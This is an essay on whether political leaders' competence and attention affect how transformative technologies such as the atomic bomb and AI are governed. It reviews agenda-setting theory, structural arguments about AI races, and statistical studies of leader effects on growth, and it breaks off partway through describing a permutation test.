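# Do the Competence and Attention of Political Leaders Shape How Transformative Technologies Are Governed?

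## What leadership capacity and attention mean, and how their effect can be tested

Political leaders differ in ability, and none of them can think seriously about more than a handful of issues at a time. *Studying Leaders and Elites* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2019) recounts how political scientists once accepted that great individuals make history, later explained events by institutions and the international system, and have recently gone back to studying individuals. Whether individual leaders matter is also an open question for transformative technologies, which could change society as much as nuclear weapons or industrialisation did. How these technologies are governed may depend on how able leaders are and how much attention they give to them.

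The atomic bomb is the most familiar case. In 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter from the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard about the possibility of such a weapon. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) estimates that the US government spent about $15 million on it over the next three years and about $1.8 billion over the three years after that. The delay looks like a failure of leadership, since Roosevelt had been warned, but it may also have been reasonable. American scientists went two years without considering the only design for a uranium bomb that would work, and a government that funds every alarming idea will waste most of the money. The timing fits both explanations. Choosing between them requires specifying exactly what was missing and estimating what would have happened if it had been there.

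### Attention, capacity and neglect

Political attention is the time and priority that leaders and legislatures give to an issue, in competition with other issues. *Agenda-setting*, a 2011 textbook chapter on the European Union, treats attention as necessary for any action on a problem. A problem's seriousness does not determine when it gets attention. For example, the European Commission took up obesity in 2005, long after the condition and its health effects had become apparent. Attention also does not guarantee action. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some policies that reach their agendas.

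Leadership capacity is the ability of political leaders to judge advice, choose able managers, decide in time and see their decisions carried out. It does not require technical knowledge. Roosevelt did not need to understand fission, but he needed someone competent to run the work. The early American bomb programme received some attention, since it had a committee and the president's interest. But its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report with the most advanced research on the bomb then available and, as Ord relates, filed it away without showing it to the scientists.

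A leader's ability has to be measured separately from the results it is supposed to explain. If the only reason to call a leader able is that the project succeeded, "able leaders make projects succeed" is true by definition. Researchers therefore look for a measure they can choose before the outcome is known, usually formal education. Krcmaric and colleagues describe some studies that link educated leaders to faster economic growth and others that find little or no relationship between a degree and behaviour in office. They doubt whether education measures competence in any meaningful sense.

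Ability is also only one way a leader can matter. A "leader effect" is the difference in an outcome that is due to who holds office rather than to circumstances. Krcmaric and colleagues list competence, beliefs and values, material interests, and reputation as sources of such effects. For example, a former soldier might take a country to war because of martial values or confidence in handling an army, and rivals might react to the leader's reputation for toughness. Evidence of a leader effect is therefore not enough to show that competence caused it.

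State capacity is the ability of government bodies to carry out decisions, and it depends on staff, expertise, money, legal powers and information. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide it into the capacity to raise revenue, coerce and administer. They advise against measuring it by a state's effects on society, because that would make a state that chooses not to use its power look the same as one that has none. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* makes a similar point by calling state capacity "latent".

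Wartime Germany comes close to a case of state capacity without sustained attention. It spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so Ord judges that it had the industrial means to build a bomb, but the authorities gave nuclear research a lower priority. The case does not isolate the effect of attention, however, because Ord thinks the main obstacle may have been a shortage of exceptional scientists, many of whom the Nazis had driven abroad.

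Neglect is a government's failure to act on a technology when usable warning was available to it. The broader idea of policy inaction has a literature of its own. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define inaction as non-intervention on an issue within a government's actual or potential jurisdiction, where other plausible interventions did not take place. They distinguish five types by their causes:

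- calculated inaction, where officials decide to wait, for instance for better evidence;
- ideological inaction, where they believe that the matter belongs to markets or citizens;
- imposed inaction, where powerful opponents would block any measure;
- reluctant inaction, where the money or the policy tools do not exist;
- inadvertent inaction, where the problem never comes into view, because early-warning routines fail or because subordinates water down bad news on its way up.

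Only inadvertent inaction is plainly a failure of attention. A leader may study an issue closely and calculate that waiting is best, and an able leader can still lose to a blocking coalition. Reluctant inaction mostly reflects a lack of state capacity. McConnell and 't Hart concede that the types are hard to tell apart in practice, because people dispute the motives for inaction as much as its effects.

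The "possibility principle", from the same paper, is a rule for judging whether a charge of neglect is fair. The analyst discards extreme and unprecedented options, then compares what a government did with what it could realistically have done. A government that lets welfare payments fall behind inflation could have adjusted them, so the omission counts as inaction. For the American bomb programme in 1939, the fair comparison is probably a better-run committee that paid for the obvious experiments and passed the British findings on at once, rather than the vast industrial effort of 1943 moved forward by four years.

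### Speed, safety and cooperation

Leaders may affect how fast a country builds a technology, how safely people use it, and whether rival states cooperate over it. A leader can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single verdict of success or failure hides these differences.

Speed is the easiest to observe, because budgets and dates record it. Safety, which covers accidents as well as deliberate use, is harder to judge, because when no disaster happens, the risk may have been low or people may have been lucky. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a worldwide reaction in the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not. Ord credits them with checking but points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review. Expert calculation failed in 1954, at the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb. The designers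 had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, and the yield was three times what they had predicted.

Cooperation includes international control, which means placing a dangerous technology under an international body instead of national governments. Public support for international control is a poor measure of cooperation. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study covering 1944 to 1951, which found that radical proposals for control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

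Ord describes one way that successfully building a technology can damage the prospects for cooperation. Before 1945, no government knew whether an atomic bomb was feasible at a price it could pay. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder forfeits its bid whether or not it wins. A government that committed too little would lose the money and get no weapon, and that risk discouraged large commitments. The bombing of Hiroshima removed the risk for every country, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards.

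Preparing to build a weapon can also destroy trust before the weapon exists. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. In February 1945 Soviet spies had reported that the two countries were buying ore, which gave Moscow evidence that its allies were working against it.

The race against Germany may still have been justified. Ord considers it reasonable given what people knew at the time, since Hitler alone might otherwise have had the bomb. But the effect of leadership capacity depends on what leaders use it for. An able president who gives full attention to building a technology may leave the world further from agreement than a distracted one would. Tests therefore have to measure attention to building and attention to control separately, and evidence that leaders can speed up a project doesn't show that they can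 make it safe.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

No one can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the leader, or the attention given, had been different. The closest substitute is a similar case with different leaders. There are several such cases for the atomic bomb, because five major powers tried to build one during the Second World War. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment", meaning that events, rather than a researcher, exposed comparable cases to different conditions. The comparison is useful, but the five powers differed in much more than leadership, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of so many differences. Germany had expelled many of its best physicists, the Soviet Union gave its programme a much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941, and Japan was short of uranium.

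The choice of cases adds a bias, because historians write about the warnings that came true. Suppose a government receives ten warnings that seem equally strong, and one is correct. A leader who ignores all ten will be remembered for ignoring the correct one, while a leader who acts on all ten will seem far-sighted, because few people will remember the nine wasted programmes. Ord acknowledges a version of this problem in his list of the people who most influenced the bomb, which he describes as somewhat biased towards those who turned out to have large effects. A fair test would start from every warning that looked serious at the time, including the false alarms, but few studies of transformative technologies have tried this.

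Causation can also run in the other direction, from events to leaders' attention. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda. *Agenda-setting* recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Western governments immediately turned their attention to terrorism, which had received much less of it before. A researcher who counted speeches about terrorism and terrorist attacks would find a correlation, and could wrongly conclude that the speeches caused the attacks. Success also draws leaders' attention. The Soviet Union expanded its atomic programme after Hiroshima in response to a technology that already worked, so a correlation between political commitment and technical progress may partly reflect leaders backing technologies that are already succeeding.

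Leaders do not take office at random. Krcmaric and colleagues separate the timing of a change of leader from the choice of the successor. Timing can distort estimates of a leader's effect. If a recession brings a government down, for example, the new leader takes office near the bottom and gets credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. Easterly and Pennings find that economic growth during a leader's tenure is mostly uninformative about that leader's contribution. The choice of successor can also distort estimates when a country picks a leader to suit its circumstances. If voters or party elites turn to a former general because war is looming, the general's background will correlate with war without having caused it.

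### What different kinds of evidence can do

Theory cannot show that leaders matter, but it can identify the situations in which they could. A leader's character can have an effect only when the leader has some discretion. It makes no difference who is in charge when law, money or rivals leave only one course open.

Statistical studies of national leaders use natural experiments to deal with timing and selection, and Santoni and Sieweke found 87 leadership studies with such designs. Some rely on deaths in office from natural causes or accidents, which make the timing of a change close to random. Others compare places where one type of candidate barely won with places where the same type barely lost. This comes close to randomising the choice of leader, although very close elections are rare for national executives. Krcmaric and colleagues stress that the designs based on deaths hold a country's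 circumstances constant, so they can show that leaders have some effect but not how large it is compared with the effect of circumstances. Most of the outcomes in these studies, such as growth and war, are also not closely related to the control of a technology.

Historians can use archives to establish who read a report and when, and what changed in the following weeks. This evidence helps a great deal in separating causes from effects in a single case, but it cannot show how often the same thing would happen again. Estimates of the losses caused by neglect are broader in scope, but each total is only as reliable as the analyst's assumption about what would have happened without that neglect.

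Experiments come closest to removing selection and reverse causation, because researchers assign treatments at random. In one common design, researchers send legislators requests for help from different kinds of constituent and record which ones get an answer. But these outcomes are minor, and how legislators handle their mail may reveal little about their judgement in an emergency. Crisis exercises involve decisions closer to those made in a real emergency and can put several groups through the same scenario, though the players know that their choices have no real consequences.

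The record of how governments have handled artificial intelligence since 2023 has an advantage over the history of the atomic bomb because nobody yet knows the outcome, so it cannot have influenced the choice of case. Researchers can use this record to study how much attention governments gave AI and what they did with it, but they cannot judge whether that attention was enough until the outcome is known.

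## Theories of when political attention and competence change outcomes

Theories of political attention start from the fact that leaders receive far more information than they can read. The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden therefore falls on the reader. A ministry can produce another report on a new technology with little effort, but the minister who reads it gives up an hour they could have spent on another problem.

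Simon concluded that a new unit reduces the load on the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it sends out. An office that screens reports for a president saves attention by holding most of them back, so its value depends on whether it holds back the right ones. Lyman Briggs held back the most important document when he filed away the British findings on the atomic bomb. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, lists control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that guide attention inside an organisation. A leader can change several of these, so leadership capacity partly determines what a government notices.

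The timing of attention also matters. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change briefly makes action possible, and advocates try to present their proposals as solutions before it closes. On this account, a leader who turns to a technology in a moment of alarm can do little unless somebody prepared a workable proposal before the issue drew much interest.

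Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), explain why governments tend to respond to problems late and then excessively. Governments can deal with only a few issues at once, so they ignore evidence as it builds up. When an issue finally gets their attention, they correct all at once, often too far. US federal budgets show this pattern, with many tiny yearly changes and more very large ones than in the rough bell curve that would result if spending followed a steady flow of news. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to institutional friction as well as inattention. Where many bodies must agree to a change, long pauses and sudden jumps would occur even under attentive leaders.

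Their earlier book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), includes the case of civilian nuclear power. After World War II, enthusiasm for the technology helped create institutions friendly to the industry, and later critical attention helped break them up. A researcher who counted only the amount of attention would treat these two periods as alike, although attention helped build the industry in the first and restrain it in the second.

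### Collingridge's dilemma

How much a leader can achieve by attending to a technology also depends on how far the technology has developed. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's development, "change is easy" but "the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), because people cannot yet predict the technology's harmful social effects. By the time those effects are apparent, the economy and society may depend on the technology too much for anyone to control it easily.

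Collingridge thought it impossible to predict the social effects of a young technology, so he preferred decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. Leaders can apply this early on, for example by avoiding dependence on a single design or supplier, without having to predict which harm will occur.

The dilemma is less severe for a weapon than for most technologies. Physicists knew that the atomic bomb could destroy a city without waiting to see its social effects. A general-purpose technology's harms are more varied and many are side effects, so Collingridge's argument applies more strongly. Agenda theories imply that the problem is worse still, because leaders often start paying attention when harm becomes visible, and by then control has become difficult.

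### Do individual leaders matter?

Even a well-timed decision may not depend on who makes it. Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967) distinguishes whether the outcome depended on what a person did from whether someone else in the same position would have done the same thing. A leader is indispensable only if the action mattered and a replacement would have acted differently.

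Greenstein named three things that make a person's actions more likely to matter. The environment must "admit of restructuring", meaning that events are not already fixed. The person must hold a position from which to influence them and have the skills to use it. Whether a replacement would have acted differently depends largely on how ambiguous the situation is. Officials who face something new, such as a technology that nobody has governed before, have no familiar cues and must fall back on their own judgement.

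These conditions are hard to test. A leader's discretion, like the leader's ability, has to be judged on evidence other than the outcome, for instance legal powers and the strength of the opposition. The condition about position also applies to officials who are not heads of government, such as Briggs.

Gautam Mukunda's 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, looks instead at how leaders reach office and proposes a "Leader Filtration Theory". Parties and other organisations usually screen candidates until the remaining ones are much alike, so replacing the winner with the runner-up would change little. Occasionally someone with very different views or abilities bypasses the screening and takes office. If the constraints on that person are weak, the effect can be very large, for good or ill. In an interview for Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda said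 leaders matter "not at all or a huge amount".

The theory predicts that unfiltered leaders will vary more in performance than filtered ones, but will not be better on average. Mukunda tested this on historians' rankings of US presidents and reports very strong support for it, with unfiltered presidents overrepresented among both the best and the worst. He also compared individual leaders with the people who might have held office instead. Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as the alternatives would have, whereas Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson, both unfiltered, made radically different decisions from their alternatives. Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany was close to what other likely prime ministers would have chosen, and where his preferences differed from theirs, British policy followed theirs. Mukunda classes Winston Churchill as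 unfiltered and finds that policy under him followed his own preferences.

If Mukunda is right about Chamberlain, a filtered leader who is unusually worried about a technology may not be able to do much about it. But rankings of presidents are an imperfect test. Historians may rank Lincoln highly partly because he governed during a civil war, and parties may be readier to accept an outsider when the country is already in trouble. Mukunda's other evidence includes eight unfiltered leaders from dictatorships, armies, business and science. He chose them because people already considered them highly consequential, so the group could not include unfiltered leaders who changed nothing. *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), Fortune's review of his later book, found the theory intriguing but did not find clear answers about how to evaluate candidates.

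Structural theories put less weight on individuals because they hold that rivalry and institutions leave most leaders with similar choices. The economist James Miller applied this reasoning to AI in a passage quoted in *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions that Luke Muehlhauser compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In Miller's example, the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI, and each can proceed slowly or quickly. Going slowly lowers the risk of destroying humanity. But if China goes slowly, hurrying gives the United States a much better chance of being first, and if China hurries, the United States will want to hurry too so as not to lose. China reasons the same way, so both hurry, although they would be safer if both went slowly. Neither president can escape this prisoner's dilemma alone by being attentive or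 clever.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, though he did not explain why. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that each government prefers a dangerous race it might win to a safer, slower one. A government that thought haste was nearly certain to kill everyone would have no reason to hurry when its rival was going slowly. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, made the related point that nobody profits if AI "runs away and kills everyone". The structural argument therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger, which good advice can change.

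The computer scientist Bill Joy, also quoted by Muehlhauser, notes that the United States unilaterally abandoned biological weapons. He attributes the decision to a realisation that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Rivalry alone did not force the United States to keep them. A structural theorist could reply that the decision simply served American interests, but somebody still had to recognise those interests.

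### Private experts and state control

Rivalry is also central to a more detailed structural theory about governments that depend on private companies for a technology. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) starts from the claim that the more expert the people a government relies on, the harder they are to control. "Competence" here means the expertise of private firms, not the ability of leaders. Firms do their best work when the government leaves them alone, but they may then neglect what it wants, develop things it does not want, or let rival states have the technology. Strict control reduces these dangers but also the benefits of the firms' expertise. No government can maximise both competence and control, so each arrangement creates dissatisfaction and eventually another reform.

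Which arrangement a government chooses depends, in this theory, on how fast the technology is changing and how strong the rivalry between states is.

| Technological change | Rivalry | Predicted approach | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its resources with those of firms |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | Encourages voluntary codes and leaves firms largely free |
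| Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise to replace that of firms |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Relies on firms but binds them with rules and sanctions |

Johansen and Kruck tested the theory on American policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 1990s, when AI was advancing slowly and the United States spent about thirteen times as much as China on defence, the government worked alongside firms and universities. Progress accelerated in the 2000s, and policy shifted to soft regulation. By 2015 American defence spending was only 3.7 times China's, and the Pentagon tried to build its own capacity, for instance by setting up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. In the early 2020s the pressures from AI progress and from competition with China were both strong. The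 government spent more on AI contractors while tightening its oversight of them, and it banned exports of advanced AI chips to China.

Johansen and Kruck conclude that these policy shifts match changes in rivalry and technology much better than changes of president or party. Soft regulation began under George W. Bush, a Republican, and continued through the first term of Barack Obama, a Democrat. The move to centralised capacity came in Obama's second term and peaked under Donald Trump, and hard regulation followed under Joe Biden.

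This is reasonable evidence against the idea that party ideology drove the policy, but it is weaker evidence that leaders are unimportant. The study covers one country, and each of the four combinations occurs only once. It classifies the later 2010s as a time of moderate technological change because patents plateaued and computing power grew steadily. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, so someone else might classify those years differently.

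The study also explains which approach the government adopted, but not how well officials carried it out, where leadership may matter more. During the period of soft regulation, the US Army relied on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a programme to link crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The Army eventually cancelled the programme, and a RAND Corporation evaluation found serious mistakes in management and planning, including unrealistic requirements. Pressure from rivals and technology could explain why the Army turned to private firms, but it did not force the Army to set unrealistic requirements.

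### The 2013 argument for hope

Muehlhauser, who led MIRI at the time, set out an optimistic argument about AI in 2013. It has three premises: visible signals will probably precede human-level AI; if they do, political and business elites will probably take safety measures; and if elites take safety measures, they will manage the creation of AI well. Muehlhauser credited the argument's basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, but he did not endorse the argument and said that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details.

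The case for expecting visible signals rests on how AI research usually progresses. New ideas often need years of gradual adjustment, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. Tests comparing machines with humans would become more frequent and comprehensive as AI approached, and researchers could also track how well AI systems improved themselves. Muehlhauser objected that the chance of no visible signals was still more than 10 per cent.

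The argument's premise that elites would act on the signals rests partly on effective measures against the danger from asteroids and the large sums that governments have spent on climate change. It also rests on the claims that self-interest favours reducing AI risk more clearly than reducing emissions, and that information becomes more widely available over time. Muehlhauser objects that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, as in the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. Both sides can cite climate change because a government can spend a great deal on a problem without solving it. The premise needs a definition of a "safety measure" that excludes token efforts.

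The remaining premise is that the measures will be enough. The argument is that leaders can find the best advice without understanding AI themselves, by relying on simple signs of expertise such as Nobel prizes, that early AI systems could help make later ones safe, and that arms races can be overcome. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably be insufficient. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views appear in *Elites and AI*, was more hopeful. He expected that before each difficult control problem, people would face slightly easier ones where failure would do slightly less harm. The cryptographer Wei Dai imagined elites making a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down, probably too late. Collingridge's dilemma supports Dai's view, since the clearest signals may arrive when the technology is hardest to change.

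The three premises are also less convincing together than separately. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that signals occur, an 80 per cent chance that elites respond to them, and an 80 per cent chance that their response is enough. All three then happen about 58 per cent of the time, so someone can find each premise likely and still seriously doubt the conclusion. The overall chance of a good outcome may be higher, because one could also come about in some other way.

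Muehlhauser thought elites would "probably not" handle AI well, but that the question deserved more investigation. For *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had dealt with comparable events, and committed in advance to publishing the whole correspondence. Good comparisons were scarce. Geomagnetic storms posed too small a risk, and the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar. Sinick was optimistic, partly because countries had used only two nuclear weapons despite having built more than 10,000. Luck may also have contributed to that record. Governments' responses to AI since 2023 test the premises about signals and safety measures more directly.

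### General competence or present concern

If leaders will eventually notice AI anyway, their competence may matter more than how worried they are now. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, argues along these lines in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He thinks that many people make predictable mistakes because they do not yet take advanced AI seriously, and that these mistakes will become rarer as its capabilities and risks become less speculative. Decision-makers' ability to respond sensibly to confusing and stressful situations will then be what matters.

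Lukas Gloor replied that people who don't take the risk seriously are somewhat likely to lack important forms of competence. He thought this inference was weaker for policy staff in Washington than for machine-learning scientists, who have more contact with the technology. Ngo agreed but said that people who worry about AI usually lack other forms of competence. He thought that skill at taking very abstract ideas seriously tends to trade off against skill at acting in complex, fast-moving situations.

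Neither Ngo nor Gloor offers data, and their disagreement depends largely on how much time passes between convincing evidence and the decisions that matter. Ngo's position is strongest if that interval is long enough. If it is short, able leaders who have ignored the issue may find that Kingdon's specialists have no proposal ready or that the easy options Collingridge describes have gone. Gloor's point applies in either case, since a leader who misjudges early evidence may also misjudge later evidence.

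### An illustrative model

A simple model makes the relation between attention and competence more precise. Its numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration:

value of attention = *a* × [*c* × *G* − (1 − *c*) × *H*]

Here *a* is the chance that a leader attends to the technology, and *c* is the chance that an attentive leader responds competently. *G* is the gain from a competent response and *H* is the harm from an incompetent one. Both are measured relative to what would happen if the leader did nothing, so inattention has a value of zero.

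If *G* is 10 and *H* is 5, the expression in brackets is 15*c* − 5. This is positive when *c* exceeds 1/3, so more attention helps above that level and does harm below it.

| Chance of attention (*a*) | Chance of a competent response (*c*) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 |

Starting from the first row, raising competence by 0.2 adds more value than raising attention by 0.3. But if leaders almost never attend to a technology and would handle it well if they did, raising attention adds more. At *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, for example, raising attention by 0.1 adds 0.85, while raising competence by 0.1 adds only 0.15.

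The threshold also depends on how much good or harm an intervention could do. Attention helps only if *c* exceeds *H*/(*G* + *H*). If a bad intervention could do 20 units of harm instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, and a leader with a 60 per cent chance of responding well would do better to leave the matter alone. Building a technology and controlling it need separate values of *c*, since a president might be very likely to run a weapons project well but much less likely to negotiate a treaty well.

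Mukunda's unfiltered leaders illustrate one limit of the model, which is that it accounts only for average competence, not how much it varies. Suppose a country can choose between a leader whose *c* is 0.6 and an equal chance of one whose *c* is 0.2 or 1. If *a* is 0.5, the average value is 2 either way, but people who fear an irreversible disaster would have good reason to prefer the more predictable leader.

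The model also treats attention and competence as independent, but attention may change how competently a government responds. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argued that, without electoral reform in the United States, AI safety will become more polarised as it becomes more prominent. If *a* rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while party conflict reduced *c* from 0.6 to 0.4, the value would fall from 2 to 0.8. The commenter gave no measurements, so the size of any such effect is unknown, but campaigners who want more political attention for a technology would need to consider what kind they are likely to get.

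## Statistical studies of national leaders

Researchers cannot observe how competently a leader would respond to a technology that does not yet exist, but they can observe whether a country does better or worse when its leader changes. Most of these studies look at economic growth, because governments have measured it for decades. Growth is also harder for a leader to influence than policy. A president can raise a weapons budget with a signature, but growth depends on millions of other people, so a leader who affects growth can probably affect some policies too.

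Another reason Jones and Olken (2005) studied growth in *Do Leaders Matter?* is that a country's growth in one decade is often a poor predictor of its growth in the next, especially in poor countries. Geography and legal traditions change too slowly to explain such reversals, but a country's leadership can change suddenly.

### Deaths in office

The economy affects who stays in office, so a correlation between leaders and growth does not show that leaders cause growth. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or in an accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

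Jones and Olken listed the 1,108 national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Excluding deaths during coups, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken also excluded 28 assassinations, since assassins may act because conditions in the country are changing. Heart disease was the most common cause of the remaining 77 deaths. Some were accidents, such as those of the Australian prime minister Harold Holt, who drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka, who was thrown from a horse. Fifteen of the 77 cases lacked usable growth figures, and five followed too closely on another leader's death in the same country. The final 57 leaders were about eight years older than the average leader in power but otherwise similar.

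For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the average over the five years after. They left out the year of the death itself, when any disruption would be greatest. Growth always fluctuates, so some difference is normal. Their test measures whether the differences around deaths are larger than usual:

*J* = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2*σ*²/*T*)

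Here *σ* is the standard deviation, or typical size, of the yearly fluctuations in a country's growth, and *T* is the number of years in each period, five. If leaders had no effect, the variance of the difference would be 2*σ*²/*T*, and *J* should be about 1. A higher value suggests that leaders differ in ways that affect growth.

The result was 1.312, so the variance of changes in growth around leaders' deaths was about 31 per cent higher than chance fluctuations would explain. If successive leaders are no more alike than two picked at random, the leader effect is *σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*). With *σ* at 6.0 percentage points, this is 6.0 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5 points of growth a year. Jones and Olken report 1.47. A leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six leaders, would therefore raise growth by about 1.5 points a year, leaving income per person about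 16 per cent higher after ten years.

The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders had no effect, a *J* this high would occur nearly 6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 5 per cent that researchers usually accept. A second test ranks the change at each death among the changes in the same country in other years, and a result this strong would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. Both results became stronger when Jones and Olken dropped leaders who had been in office for less than two years. When they pretended that each death had happened five years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths were responsible.

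The average change in growth was almost zero because growth rose after some deaths and fell after others. The study therefore shows that leaders differ in their effect on growth, but not that a leader's death usually reduces it.

Mozambique had one of the sharpest reversals in economic growth. Samora Machel, who had led the guerrilla movement Frelimo, became president in 1975, set up a one-party communist state and nationalised all private land. Most Portuguese settlers fled and a new insurgency began. Income per person shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year until Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets, multi-party democracy and peace with the insurgents, and growth after Machel's death averaged 2.4 per cent a year.

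The crash determined when Machel left office but not who replaced him. Any successor might have abandoned policies that had failed so badly, or an economy that had shrunk so much might have recovered under almost anyone. One case cannot rule out these possibilities. The statistical result depends on all 57 deaths, including many after which growth hardly changed.

### Why autocrats appear to matter more

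Theories of indispensable leaders predict larger effects where a leader has more freedom to act. Jones and Olken tested this using the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic countries to +10 for the most democratic. They counted leaders as autocrats if their country scored zero or less in the year before they died. For the 29 autocrats, *J* was 1.621, which implies that a leader one standard deviation above average raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 democratic leaders, *J* was 1.000, the value expected by chance.

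Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but the test found no effect for the 15 whose countries had parties. The effect was also stronger where there was no legislature. These groups are small, but the results all suggest that institutions limit what a leader can change.

The finding for democracies has two possible explanations. Laws and opponents may stop democratic leaders from changing growth much. Alternatively, elections may produce successors so similar to their predecessors that changing leaders makes little difference, as Mukunda's filtration theory would predict. *J* would be close to 1 in either case. The distinction matters for technology policy because, under the second explanation, an unusual democratic leader could have a large effect.

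Jones and Olken also applied their tests to specific policies. Inflation changed after autocrats died, probably because many of them controlled monetary policy. They found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict, though conflicts are rare enough that the test could have missed a real effect. Still, leaders can affect one outcome without affecting another, so a leader effect on growth does not establish one on how a country handles a dangerous technology.

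### Telling one leader from another

Studies can show that leaders differ without identifying which ones are good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately, adapting a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers add to their pupils' test scores.

They first subtracted each region's average growth in each year, so that a leader would not get credit for a worldwide boom. They treated the remainder as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect, and noise, which includes luck and data errors. The standard deviation was 1.33 percentage points for leader effects, 0.65 for country effects and 4.58 for noise.

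A calculation with round numbers shows the problem this creates. Suppose leaders differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and yearly noise has one of 5 points. Over a four-year term the noise partly averages out, but only to 5/√4, or 2.5 points, which is still larger than the differences between leaders. If there are no country effects, the best estimate of a leader's contribution multiplies the growth record by

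1.5² / (1.5² + 5²/4) ≈ 0.26.

A leader whose economy grew 4 points faster than normal would get credit for only about 1 point, or a quarter of the difference. After 20 years in office, that share rises to about 64%. But few other leaders will then have governed the country long enough to provide a comparison, so it is hard to separate the leader's effect from the country's own tendency to grow.

Easterly and Pennings tested their method on simulated data, in which they knew each leader's true contribution. Taking the growth record at face value gave a typical error of 3.22 points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good reduced the error to 1.50, and the best method reduced it only a little further, to 1.28.

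In the real data, 602 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years had contributions that could not be distinguished from zero. Of the other 44, Seretse Khama, who led Botswana after independence, had the largest positive contribution. Raoul Cédras, who led a 1991 coup in Haiti that provoked crippling trade sanctions, had the most negative. Chissano was also among the 44, with about 2 points a year, but Machel was not. Neither was Deng Xiaoping, because Chinese growth was very noisy and also high under most other Chinese leaders.

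Some of the results look odd. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon are among the leaders with negative contributions, partly because Europe was growing quickly while they were in office. Emílio Médici of Brazil is among the best, although people often credit the boom of the early 1970s to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. Médici may deserve credit for keeping a good minister, since leadership capacity includes choosing able managers, but growth figures cannot show whether he chose well or was lucky.

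If decades of growth figures cannot identify most of the good leaders, the outcome of a single technology project is even weaker evidence of a leader's ability.

### A test that shuffles the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every leader instead of only those who died in office. It has four steps:

1. Calculate how much of the variation in growth the leaders' terms appear to explain.
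2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term the same.
3. Calculate again how much the shuffled terms appear to explain.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, and count how often the shuffled order does better than the real one.

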